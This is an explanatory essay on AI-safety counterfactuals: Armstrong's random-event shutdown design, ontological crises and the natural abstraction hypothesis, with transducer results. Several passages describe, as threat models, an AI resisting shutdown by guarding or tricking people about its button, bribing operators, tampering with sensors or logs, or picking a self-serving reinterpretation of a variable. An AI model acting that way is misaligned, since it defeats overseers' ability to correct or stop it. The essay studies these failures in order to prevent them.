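# Natural abstractions as stable variables for counterfactuals an agent cannot manipulate

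## Counterfactuals an agent cannot manipulate, and their dependence on its world model

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some event had turned out differently. Several proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe depend on counterfactuals. For example, a designer may want a system to act as it would have acted if nobody had pressed its shutdown button, or to measure its side effects against what would have happened if it had stayed switched off. To follow such an instruction, the system needs a world model, an internal representation of its environment that it uses to predict what follows from events and actions. The counterfactual refers to variables in that model, such as whether the button is down. But a system that keeps learning will eventually replace its model with a more detailed or more accurate one, possibly with different variables. This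 replacement, called a refinement, can change what the designer's instruction means, and a system that benefits from a particular meaning may be able to influence the change.

One suggested remedy is to state the counterfactual only in terms of natural abstractions. An abstraction is a variable that summarises many low-level details and discards the rest, as temperature does for the motion of molecules. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world has low-dimensional summaries that many kinds of learner, including humans, come to use. A counterfactual about such a summary might keep its meaning however much the system's world model improves. This depends partly on what a causal model is and how much data is needed to identify one.

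### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave causal models their standard mathematical form, the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of background variables, a set of internal variables, a function for each internal variable that computes its value from some of the other variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables are latent, meaning that the model uses them to explain observations but nobody observes them directly. An intervention, written do(T = 1), sets the variable T to 1 from outside the model by replacing the function for T with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged.

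One of their examples concerns a medical treatment. Let T be 1 if a patient takes the treatment and R be 1 if the patient recovers, with R = 0 for a patient who dies. The background variables are two fair coin flips, U1 and U2, each 0 or 1. Here are three possible sets of mechanisms:

- Model A: T = U1 and R = U2, so the treatment does nothing.
- Model B: T = 1 when the two flips agree. R = 1 when U1 = 1, and also when T = 1 and U2 = 1.
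- Model C: T = U1. R equals U2 for a treated patient and 1 − U2 for an untreated one.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in each of the four combinations of T and R | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Recovery rate if everyone takes the treatment | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recovery rate if nobody takes it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a patient who took it and died would have recovered without it | 0 | 0 | 1 |

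We cannot tell the three models apart by observing patients. A randomised trial can distinguish model B from the other two, because in B forcing the treatment on everyone raises the recovery rate, but no trial separates A from C. To answer the question in the last row, we first infer the background variables from what happened. In both A and C, a patient who took the treatment and died had U1 = 1 and U2 = 0. We then set T to 0, keep those background values, and recompute R. Model A gives R = 0, so the patient would have died anyway, while model C gives R = 1, so the treatment killed the patient.

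Bareinboim and colleagues call these layers of question associational, interventional and counterfactual. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that if one draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability is zero that data from a lower layer determine all the answers in a higher one. There are exceptions. For example, if T copies a coin flip and R copies T, observation and experiment together determine every counterfactual. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats a small deterministic version of the gap, in which causal models fit the same recorded history but differ under intervention. Researchers do draw causal conclusions from limited data, by adding assumptions about the mechanisms, such as which variables have no direct effect on others.

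The upper two layers are easy to confuse, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) repeat an example in *Causal Inference* that shows the difference. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. The interventional effect of guessing heads instead of tails is zero, since either guess wins half the time. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have made you $10,000 richer. Even randomised experiments generally can't answer such counterfactual questions, because the answers depend on the joint distribution of the two outcomes and we observe only one outcome for each person.

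The same holds for a shutdown button. An engineer could find out by trial what happens when nobody presses it, which is an interventional question. It is a counterfactual question to ask what would have happened just now if nobody had pressed it. Two AI systems could predict very well, experiment freely, and agree on every result, yet still flatly contradict each other on the counterfactual question, as models A and C do.

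### Armstrong's random event

*Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015), a short forum post of 12 February, proposed a way to choose the event that defines a counterfactual. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a counterfactual query whose answer the agent cannot shift in its own favor. "Nobody pressed the button" is a poor choice of event because it depends on people, whom a capable AI can persuade or obstruct.

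Armstrong starts instead from a random event X that the AI cannot affect. X could be a well-defined chaotic process, or the recorded but unrevealed result of a past process. It could also involve the AI's own decisions, if the AI has no access to the relevant information. The designers arrange the world so that whatever they care about depends on X. For a question-answering system, a machine might erase the answer before anyone reads it if X takes a particular value. For an AI whose goals people may want to change, the change might go through only if X takes a particular value and some other condition holds. The designers make X = 1 almost certain, leave X = 0 possible, and define the counterfactual as X = 0.

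With the shutdown button, the correction takes effect only if someone presses the button and X = 1. The AI plans for the case X = 0, where the button does nothing, so it gains nothing by guarding the button or by tricking someone into pressing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later placed this sort of behaviour in a family of techniques. One aim is to let rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. Another is "effective disbelief", in which the agent behaves as if some event could never happen, as the AI here does with X = 1.

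The proposal has a merit that the post leaves implicit. Since X is random and shares no causes with anything else in the model, learning that X = 0 and setting X to 0 from outside lead to the same predictions. Randomised trials work for the same reason. The designer's question therefore moves from the counterfactual layer to one that a trial could in principle answer, and disagreements like the one between A and C no longer affect the answer. The drawback is that the question changes slightly, because the AI now works out what follows when X = 0 rather than what would have followed if X had been 0 on a particular past occasion when it was 1.

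Armstrong ended the post by asking for problems, and two commenters raised some. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that the construction amounts to causal decision theory, the rule of choosing whichever act has the best causal consequences. The test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a very good predictor, Omega, has put a large sum in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave an open box containing a small sum. Let X = 1 mean that Omega is correct, and X = 0 mean that the agent may act differently from the prediction. An agent that decides on the assumption X = 0 treats the contents of the closed box as independent of its choice, and so takes both boxes. Agents who reason this way tend to find the closed box empty, so many decision theorists count this result against causal decision theory.

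Armstrong did not at first see the connection, so Soares explained it with an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. To evaluate defection, the agent must predict a world in which it defects, and someone has to decide whether the copy also defects in that world. Armstrong answered that he meant the method for counterfactuals about some other event, possibly a past one, that could have turned out differently, and not for counterfactuals about the agent's own decision. This reply seems sufficient for the button, but it narrows the proposal, since an agent that uses the method still needs a separate way to compare its own options.

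Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with Soares and added two objections that the reply does not answer. One is that conditioning on a very improbable event leads to strange beliefs. Suppose an AI gives a one-in-a-million chance to the sceptical hypothesis that it is in a simulation whose creators always make X come up 0, and that X = 0 is also a one-in-a-million event on the ordinary view. Once the AI assumes X = 0, the two views are about equally likely, so it will give the simulation about half the weight in its plans. If X = 0 instead has a one-in-a-hundred chance on the ordinary view, the probability of the sceptical hypothesis rises only to about one in ten thousand. The probability of X = 0 therefore cannot safely fall below some floor. Christiano warned that trying to remove the floor by giving the AI an extremely confident model of the world creates other oddities.

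The objection Christiano thought more serious concerns how an AI's operators would react to an unlikely event. Armstrong had elsewhere described an AI with explosives attached and a button that works 99.9999% of the time, where the AI acts as though the explosives will never go off. Such an AI's behaviour depends heavily on what its operators do when the button fails. Christiano guessed that they would panic and turn the AI off anyway. He advised conditioning on events that are reasonably likely.

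Armstrong's later post, *humans get different counterfactuals*, answers this second objection by adding a stage. The signal that turns the AI on first passes through an event Y, which blocks it 1% of the time, and then through X, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People see only that the signal failed, not which stage blocked it, so they will conclude with probability of about 1 − 100ε that Y was responsible. They can plan for a 1% failure by making commitments in advance, so they neither lose faith in their whole picture of reality nor just switch the AI on again. The AI still defines its counterfactual by X. This looks like a good repair for the human side, although Armstrong concedes that it is useless where the X = 0 case is itself extremely dangerous. It does not address the sceptical hypotheses, since the AI still conditions on an event of probability ε.

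### How a change of meaning lets manipulation back in

All of these exchanges are about whether the AI could affect X, on the assumption that "X" refers to one definite thing in the world. An AI that bribes the button's operator or biases the random device is tampering with the event. Reinterpretation is a different failure, in which the AI refines its world model and "X = 0" comes to describe something else, or nothing in particular. This can happen without any contact with the event.

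Suppose X is a coin flip that a sealed device recorded last year, and the AI's model represents it with a single variable, "the recorded bit". A better, more detailed model distinguishes the magnetic state inside the device, the copy that a controller fetches, and the entry in a log. All three have matched in every case so far, so past observations don't determine which of them "the recorded bit" referred to. The AI cannot touch the sealed device, but it may well be able to write to the log. If the AI is free to decide which of these three variables keeps the old name, it can choose the log entry and then tamper with it without breaking the seal.

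The AI can also manipulate the counterfactual without a successor that it can write to. Suppose the counterfactual is worth 2 units to the AI on one reading of the old variable and 10 on another, and the AI can influence neither underlying event. If it selects the reading by its payoff, it gets 10. It has then changed the answer in its favor without changing anything outside itself, which an un-manipulable counterfactual is supposed to rule out.

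Agents that learn what to value can have the same incentive. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how a conflict between learning future values and following current ones gives an agent a motive to manipulate the process that selects its values. Choosing a variable's successor is the same type of selection process whenever the agent's goals refer to that variable. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) identifies several problems that arise when agents learn their reward function while optimising for it. An agent that refines its world model while pursuing a goal stated in that model's terms is in a similar position. Indifference methods have the same problem, because they make the agent indifferent to an event as described in a world model.

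### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc named the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which calls a world model an ontology. An agent whose utility function is defined over the states of one ontology faces an ontological crisis when it adopts another, because the function may not assign definite values to the new states. The agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan. Similarly, a counterfactual defined in one ontology may have no definite meaning in another.

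An agent could avoid the crisis by having goals only about its own sensory inputs, because the possible sequences of inputs stay the same through any change of ontology. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may seek to manipulate. The equivalent here would be to define "the button is down" as a certain reading on a certain sensor. That definition would still apply after the agent refined its world model, but it would encourage the agent to tamper with the sensor.

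De Blanc constructs a map φ from the states of the new ontology to those of the old, and values each new state by the old states φ sends it to. The map is probabilistic, so one new state may correspond to a spread of old ones. It should depend on the structure of the two models and not on the labels of their states, and for nearly identical models it should be close to a one-to-one matching. De Blanc looks for φ together with a map in the reverse direction, so that either model can simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating back should give a nearly correct prediction. Predictions of sensory data should also match. The errors are scored by a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and a search program tries to make this sum small.

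De Blanc tested the method on a robot whose model of a corridor has four positions and is then replaced by a model with five. The robot's goal is to stand at the right-hand end, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The search found several local optima, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. In that solution, each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one, and the second and fourth positions map to the old second and third. The middle position maps to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The robot still assigns a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other position, as one would hope.

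The goal in this example was easy for the method to handle because the right-hand end produces distinctive sensor readings. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would have valued the new middle position at about one half. No fact determines whether the new middle position counts as the old "second position".

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says he means to open the subject. He notes that it covers only a certain class of models and is not computationally tractable for large ones. He imagines the programmer specifying a whole family of possible ontologies and finishing the translation into each one before the agent is turned on. The agent then has no chance to manipulate the choice of successor, because the rule fixes it in advance, by structure and without regard to payoff. But this approach requires the designers to foresee every ontology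 the agent might adopt. The scoring rule also checks predictions about the agent's actions and senses, which belong to the lower two layers, so two translations could score equally well and still disagree about a counterfactual.

### Vanishing, splitting and ambiguous setting

A variable can disappear when an agent refines its world model. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a particular temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, that definition no longer refers to anything. A counterfactual about a variable that has disappeared has no answer until someone supplies a replacement.

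Splitting is harder to notice, since the old word still seems to apply. Newtonian mechanics has a single quantity called mass. Special relativity has a rest mass, which does not depend on speed, and a relativistic mass, which grows with it. The two are practically equal at everyday speeds, so nothing in a Newtonian's experience determines which one they meant by "mass". The recorded bit splits in the same way. The successors all fit the old data and differ only in new conditions, and a counterfactual is very often a question about new conditions.

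In the last kind of failure, it is unclear how to set the variable. This can happen even when the variable is preserved and everyone agrees on its value in every actual case. Wang and colleagues discuss the causal effect of obesity, defined as a body mass index above 30, on heart disease. This definition is precise as a measurement but leaves the treatment ill-defined, because a person can get below 30 through exercise, surgery or a wasting illness, and we would expect these to affect the heart differently. Statisticians exclude such cases by assuming that a treatment has only one version. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues more generally that a causal model yields predictions about the world only once somebody has determined which real actions count as which interventions. An action that counts as setting a treatment should presumably change the treatment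 in the intended way without changing how the outcome depends on it.

"The button is up" doesn't specify why the button is up. The operator may have decided against pressing it, the mechanism may have jammed, or the operator may have been dead. An AI that may choose among these worlds can choose the one that best suits its goals. Armstrong's random event is less open to this than an ordinary variable, because a physical device does sometimes produce X = 0, so there is a fact about how that happens. This protection lasts only while the AI's model still has a variable recognisable as X.

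### The argument from natural abstractions

De Blanc's temperature example looks different if temperature can be defined without atoms. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses temperature as a model case of a variable that should carry over from one ontology to another. In a gas at thermal equilibrium, separate chunks all have the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed state of one chunk provides no further information about the others. An agent that discards atoms still has to account for what the chunks have in common. The hope is that the variables in safety designs are like this, so that when the agent's ontology changes, the world determines which new variable replaces the old one and the agent has no choice to exploit.

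Spelled out, the argument needs four premises. Let V be the variable over which the designers state their counterfactual.

1. Convergence: capable learners that model the same environment, humans among them, share abstractions. If V is such an abstraction in one learner's world model, the others' models contain a variable from which one can recover V, at least approximately, and which one can recover from V.
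2. Persistence: refinement keeps these abstractions. Whatever more accurate or more detailed model the agent later adopts, it contains a successor to V, and any two candidates for the successor agree up to a small error, in new conditions as well as old ones.
3. Transfer: shared variables give the same counterfactuals. If two world models both contain V and the outcome of interest, then given the same evidence they assign the same probabilities to that outcome had V taken another value.
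4. Coverage: the variables that safety designs need are among the shared ones. Depending on the design, these include the state of a button, whether anyone has read a message, whether the AI is inactive, what counts as harm, and what people prefer.

If all four hold, a counterfactual over V has an answer that refinement does not change and that the agent cannot alter by choosing a convenient interpretation. The agent may still be able to tamper with V itself, since a natural variable can be easy to manipulate, as temperature is with a thermostat. The argument therefore supplements Armstrong's random event rather than replacing it.

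Convergence has the most everyday evidence. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before hearing the word. They also cite the human-interpretable structure inside neural networks and engineers' success in grafting parts of one network onto another. They weigh this evidence against a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make identical predictions with quite different internal parts. The evidence comes from existing humans and networks, whereas persistence concerns models that nobody has built yet. For persistence, they offer a theorem that guarantees translation for variables that meet certain conditions. The theorem assumes that the two agents already agree on the probabilities of the relevant observations.

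Transfer has to be a separate premise because agreement on observations belongs to the lowest layer of the causal hierarchy and does not guarantee agreement on counterfactuals. Models A and C have the same treatment and recovery variables and agree on every observable and experimental fact about them, yet they imply opposite counterfactuals about the patient who died. Coverage is also independent of the other premises. Temperature is easy to rediscover because of regularities in gases, and it takes a separate argument to show that similar regularities underlie harm or what a person wants.

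## Whether the environment singles out one set of abstractions

The convergence premise could be true for two reasons. The world might contain summaries so useful that every capable learner arrives at them. Or the learners we can examine might agree because people built them similarly and trained them on similar data. Either would explain why a current AI system has a concept of a button much like ours, but only the first gives much reason to think the system will keep this concept after it replaces its world model.

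### The claims inside the hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, describes everyday abstraction as summarising the information from a chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". Someone who wants to know whether a kettle across the room will boil soon needs the temperature and volume of the water and the power of the heater, and can ignore the path of every molecule. The hypothesis combines several claims:

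- The world abstracts well. For most systems, the information that matters far away has a much lower dimension than the system itself.
- Many kinds of learner come to use approximately the same summaries.
- Most human concepts are summaries of this kind.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. The world might offer good summaries that few learners find. People and their machines might share all their concepts even though the world would have supported others equally well. Capable machines might agree with one another on summaries that no human has thought of. In the argument about counterfactuals, the convergence premise is the claim that learners agree. The claim about human concepts is relevant to coverage, and the claim about the world is the best support for persistence.

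Wentworth claims that we can *pick* chunks of the world so that their summaries have few dimensions, and argues that science could not work as it does unless something like this were often true. This seems right, since an experimenter who had to control every molecule in the building would never repeat a result. But another learner might pick different chunks and get summaries that work equally well and do not translate into ours.

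### Agreement that depends on the learners

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post of May 2026, keeps the claim that learners converge on similar abstractions but does not treat their agreement as evidence about the world. It draws on convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but have much the same shape, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy. That shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same seas with a quite different body. On this view, learners converge when they face similar data and pressures and have few good solutions available, and they may stop agreeing when any of these conditions changes.

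Computation uses energy, so compression helps every learner. An atomically precise description of an apple has about 10^25 degrees of freedom, but for many purposes a few variables, such as position and momentum, are enough. Learners should therefore agree very widely on arithmetic and on solid bodies in space. Aliens of roughly our size might also share our concepts of liquids, containers and tools. We should expect them to have concepts of apples, money and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

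The post's best evidence comes from image classifiers. A standard classifier labels ordinary photographs much as people do, but very slight changes to the pixels can make it label a picture "toaster" when a person still sees an apple. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to be consistent across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the attacks that still worked changed the image in ways that make sense to people. For example, an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. A human-like concept of a mountain can apparently be learned from internet photographs, but the networks learned it only with the added consistency requirement.

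A defender of natural abstractions can reply that an animal walking up to an apple sees it at many sizes, so the environment arguably requires consistency across scales, which a collection of still photographs leaves out. Even so, the toaster is a bad sign for persistence. The classifier's concept and the human one agree in all ordinary cases, but an optimiser finds the cases where they differ. An AI that gains from a particular reading of "the button is up" is also an optimiser looking for such cases.

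Which hypothesis is true matters when an agent refines its world model. The agent then has new data, and may also have a new architecture, new sensors or a new training objective, but the world is the same. If the world alone fixes an abstraction, whatever fixed it before the refinement is still there afterwards. But if the abstraction depended on similar training, the refinement may remove what made the agent agree with us.

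A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that the two hypotheses are so far apart. They argued that the pressures that matter are close to universal, because every learner gains from predicting well and from saving time and memory. If those two pressures are enough, a convergent abstraction is as stable as a natural one. The commenter conceded that if learners must share further pressures, the hypothesis becomes too weak to be worth caring about. Standard image classifiers are a partial test of this view. Their training rewards prediction and their size is limited, yet they learned a concept of an apple that differs from ours. But these classifiers are not very capable in general, and the commenter could say that greater capability would remove this difference.

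Other commenters argued about whether "natural" has a fixed meaning. One pointed out that grouping things by similarity depends on the coordinates, since colours that are close together in red, green and blue may be far apart in hue, saturation and lightness. Another replied that research on natural abstractions uses information theory to avoid this dependence, and gave the example of dots drawn from two sources and then warped by a smooth, reversible map. No clusters remain visible, but the shortest description of the dots still involves two sources, and one can guess fairly well which source each dot came from. The first commenter answered that nobody has established a privileged measure of this kind. The reply about information theory does seem to deal with coordinates, because a reversible warp does not change how much information one variable carries about another. But it does not settle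 which parts of the world a learner should treat as variables, which is the choice that Wentworth's "pick" leaves open.

### Senses, constraints and goals

Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* goes further, arguing that when two systems share abstractions, the reason lies almost entirely in similarities between the systems. Harwood suspects that defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis would excuse nearly any proposed counterexample. They could say that a system with a black-and-white camera has no concept of blue because its senses are different, that someone who has never encountered a computer has no concept of a laptop because their environment is different, and that a tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history will not form the concept of Bulgaria because it lacks the brain for it. If every such case is exempt, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim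 that identical systems have identical abstractions.

Harwood uses a small game to isolate the effect of constraints and goals. The board has 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor, can flip the pixel under it, and receives a score after a million steps. Suppose the player earns a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. If it has plenty of memory, its program can store a separate rule for each of the 36 positions and never use the concept of a half. If training penalises long programs, the player will probably learn one rule for each half. A second player has the same senses and the same pressure towards short programs, but earns points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4 × 4 square. Harwood expects this player to divide the board into rim and centre, and to have no concept of halves.

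The game is weaker evidence than it looks. The board starts in a random configuration, so if the pixels are independent, the player can't learn anything about one region from another. Apart from the layout of the grid, such an environment has no regularities for a natural abstraction to summarise, so unsurprisingly the goals determine the grouping. Gases do have such regularities, and a cook and an engine builder both need temperature despite their different goals.

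One commenter changed the game by putting both players on the same board. Each player then has to predict what the other will do, so the one that cares about halves also needs the concepts of rim and centre. Similarly, an AI system that shares a world with people will predict them better if it models the concepts they act on, whatever its own goals are.

Harwood considered a related case, the dances honeybees use to tell each other where nectar is. People can learn what the dances mean, but it took years of study by researchers who set out to understand bees, and Harwood thinks it is misleading to call this natural convergence. Deliberate study might be good enough for stating a counterfactual. But using a concept to model the world is different from having a theory about creatures who use it. An AI might know what people mean by a word and still plan with other variables, and its theory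 of people will also change with refinement.

In the fullest reply to Harwood, a commenter accepted only the condition that the systems share an environment. The commenter argued that greater capability can overcome a difference in senses. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people were capable enough to exploit them. Differences in goals and constraints should not matter either, as long as they reward general-purpose ability and the system attains it. The commenter agreed that a lack of convergence under different goals would be among the clearest refutations of the hypothesis.

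The reply rests on the argument that an agent needs natural abstractions to reason both correctly and efficiently. An agent can reason correctly without abstractions, for instance by simulating every particle, but this may take exponentially more computation or data. If it uses an abstraction that does not match the world, it can reason efficiently, but its predictions will be wrong. The commenter added that any environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, from which weaker agents use different subsets.

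The argument about counterfactuals would be much stronger if the usable abstractions formed a discrete set. If they form a continuum, an agent could replace V at each refinement with a slightly different variable that predicts almost as well and suits its goals better, and many small steps could take it far from the original. In a discrete set, V would have no near neighbours for the agent to move to. However, the argument from computational limits supports the use of *some* abstractions much better than it supports a discrete set of them. An agent with more computation may also be able to use finer variables than ours.

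Physics gives mixed evidence. Even thermodynamics, the standard example of the hypothesis, involves some choice. Boltzmann's entropy measures how many microscopic states fit a macroscopic description, but positions and velocities vary continuously, so one has to divide the possibilities into cells before counting them. Changing the size of the cells only adds a constant to the entropy. The choice of macroscopic description matters more, because an observer who tracks different quantities will group the microscopic states differently. A defender can answer that some descriptions predict much better than others, which is what the hypothesis claims. The case for temperature also seems stronger because a gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have a temperature, although they have very little in common at small scales. But Newtonian mass was easy to use and correct to within the accuracy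 of every measurement of its day, and relativity still split it into rest mass and relativistic mass.

Agreement among current AI systems doesn't settle whether the environment singles out one set of abstractions, because most of these systems learn from photographs and text that people produced, often with instruments built around human senses. We would expect them to share many human concepts either way. Capable learners with different data, sensors and goals would provide more informative evidence.

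Harwood also suggests ways to repair the hypothesis. One, which Harwood credits to Alex Altair, is a quantitative version in which small changes to an agent's goals change its abstractions only slightly, and large changes to its abstractions require exponentially different goals. Another is to prove that an agent cannot achieve its goals better than chance unless it uses a particular set of abstractions. There are already mathematical answers to the narrower question of whether a fixed pattern of actions and observations has a single smallest world model for learners to converge on.

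### World models as machines with hidden states

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses transducers as a mathematical model of world models. A transducer is a machine with hidden states. At each step it receives an action, produces an output and moves to a new state. Formally, it consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of outputs O, a probability distribution over starting states, and a rule κ(s′, o | s, a). The rule gives the probability that the machine will produce output o and move to state s′ if it receives action a in state s.

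The transducer's interface gives the probability of each sequence of outputs for each sequence of actions, which is everything one can find out about the transducer from outside. Because the agent can choose any actions, one can use the interface to answer interventional questions about those actions as well as questions about passive observation.

In Cifuentes's simplest example, the machine has two states, s0 and s1, and starts in s0. It outputs 0 in s0 and 1 in s1. The action "continue" then moves it to the other state, and "stay" leaves it where it is. If the agent always chooses "continue", it sees 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If it chooses continue, stay, stay, continue, continue, it sees 0, 1, 1, 1, 0.

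Cifuentes also gives a four-state machine with the same interface. Its extra states s2 and s3 duplicate s0 and s1, so merging s2 with s0 and s3 with s1 recovers the smaller machine. Cifuentes calls this kind of merger a reduction. It maps every state of the larger machine to a state of the smaller one, covering all of the smaller machine's states. For each state and action, it preserves the probability of every combination of an output and a merged next state. A reduction therefore never changes the interface.

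Suppose that all the transducers for some interface reduce to a single smallest one. Any agent's correct model of this interface, however elaborate, then contains the smallest model, because the reduction maps each of its detailed states to a state of the smallest one. If the variable V depends only on the state of the smallest model, V has a definite successor in every such agent's model, as the persistence premise requires. In the example, "the next output will be 1" is such a variable. It is true in s1 for the small machine and in s1 and s3 for the large one, and no agent can choose otherwise.

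Whether a common smallest model exists depends on which transducers we allow. The definition above covers general transducers. In a predictive transducer, the hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs contain. A linear transducer replaces the hidden states with a vector, which each action-output pair multiplies by a matrix. The vector's entries may be negative, so we cannot always interpret them as probabilities of hidden states.

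The results for identical behaviour come from *AI in a vat* by Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025). They wanted to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release, and asked how small such a world can be before an agent can tell it from a full simulation. Cifuentes extended their results to behaviour that is only similar, since agents that learn from slightly different data will have slightly different interfaces.

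| Kind of transducer | Behaviour is identical | Behaviour differs slightly |
|---|---|---|
| General | There may be no common smallest model | There may be none even approximately |
| Linear | A common smallest model exists | The smallest models differ in proportion to the behaviour, for interfaces of finite dimension |
| Predictive | A common smallest model exists | The same holds only if predictions are close after every possible history |

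### One coin or two

Rosas and colleagues note that merging equivalent states in a general transducer usually does not lead to the smallest possible model of the interface. Different starting models can end up at different places, none of which one can reduce any further. Cifuentes proves that tolerating errors does not help, with a counterexample that we can think of as a machine with two buttons. The first press of either button produces only a start signal. The second press produces a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and every later press repeats that digit. Here are two models of the machine:

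- One coin: at the first press the machine flips a coin, and it shows the result from then on. This takes three states.
- Two coins: at the first press the machine flips one coin for each button. The button that the agent presses next determines which coin's result the machine shows from then on. This takes seven states: one for the start, four for the combinations of the two coins, and two for the digit on display.

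Both models have the same interface, because the digit is a fair coin flip whichever button the agent presses. But no model that reproduces this interface simplifies both. The two-coin model has a state where the left coin is 0 and the right coin is 1, so the left button shows 0 and the right button shows 1. In the one-coin model, every state shows the same digit for both buttons, and the same is true of any model that simplifies it and reproduces the interface. The two-coin model's mixed state therefore has nothing to map to.

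Cifuentes measures the error of an approximate reduction by the largest difference it makes to the probability of any event in a single step, so the error lies between 0 and 1. For a common simplification that reproduces the interface exactly, the error must be 1, the maximum. With no restrictions on how the simplification behaves, the error is still at least 1/2.

This failure matters for counterfactuals. Suppose the agent gets the start signal, presses the left button and sees a 0. If it had pressed the right button instead, it would certainly have seen a 0 under the one-coin model, but would have had an even chance of seeing a 1 under the two-coin model. The agent cannot settle this by testing the buttons further, just as no trial could separate models A and C of the medical treatment.

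Linear models avoid the problem. The smallest one can be found from a table with a row for each history and a column for each possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of the whole sequence of outputs given its actions. This table is the Hankel matrix of the interface, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is the dimension of the smallest linear model. In the alternating machine, every possible history leads to s0 or s1, so the table has only two distinct non-zero rows and the dimension is two. In the button machine, the row for "start signal" is the sum of the rows for "start signal, then 0" and "start signal, then 1". This leaves three independent rows, so three dimensions are enough. The state where the two coins differ causes no trouble, because no history reveals it separately from the other combinations.

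All the linear models of an interface reduce to the smallest one. Rosas and colleagues derive their version of this result from earlier proofs about hidden Markov models, which are transducers without actions. However, the smallest model has negative entries, so its hidden states can't be simulated by random sampling, and Rosas and colleagues conclude that the most efficient world models are hard to interpret.

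The smallest linear model is unique only up to an invertible change of coordinates, so two agents can translate each other's vectors, but no axis in either model has to stand for "the button is down". Predictions such as "the chance of seeing a 1 after these three actions" are exactly the same in both models, but relying on them means returning to definitions in terms of sensor readings, which de Blanc rejected because they encourage tampering.

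The smallest predictive model, called the ε-transducer, has one state for each group of histories that lead to the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. For the button machine, it has four states: nothing has happened yet, the start signal has appeared, the digit is 0, and the digit is 1. Neither coin model is predictive, because the coins determine the digit before the agent can know it. But whether an agent believes in one coin or two, it will expect 0 and 1 with equal probability after the start signal. Its beliefs about hidden states, updated by Bayes' rule, therefore reduce to the same four-state model. Rosas and colleagues prove that this always happens, and infer that any optimal predictor that keeps refining its beliefs must eventually reach the ε-transducer, whatever world model it uses.

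This is probably the strongest result in favour of convergence. It shows that ideal predictors with the same interface must agree on everything they expect to observe, but they can still disagree about hidden mechanisms. The two agents still contradict each other about what the other button would have shown, and the four-state model can't be used to settle the disagreement because it contains nothing that connects the digit from one button with the digit from the other. Safety designs often refer to hidden mechanisms, such as what a sealed device recorded.

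### Small differences and rare events

Two learners will almost never have exactly the same interface. Suppose that, for every sequence of actions, the probabilities the two interfaces assign to any event differ by at most ε. Cifuentes proves that if the first interface has finite dimension and ε is small enough, the smallest linear model of the second has an approximate reduction to the smallest linear model of the first, with an error of at most 2Γε. The constant Γ depends only on the first interface and on the histories and continuations used to describe it, so the bound on the structural difference is proportional to ε.

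Γ comes from inverting a table of probabilities, so when the interface barely distinguishes some of its states, Γ becomes large and the range of permitted ε becomes small. The theorem covers only the smallest linear models, and Cifuentes has no uniform bound for larger ones. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks favour linear models because their internal representations are vectors. No experiment has yet found a linear model inside a neural network, though experimenters have found signs of predictive models.

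Transducers that are close in structure also behave similarly, though errors accumulate. If one general transducer reduces to another with error ε, and we discount differences at each later step by a factor γ, the total difference in behaviour is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, the bound is 100ε. Without discounting, there is no useful bound, since even a tiny error per step can eventually make the machines' behaviour completely different.

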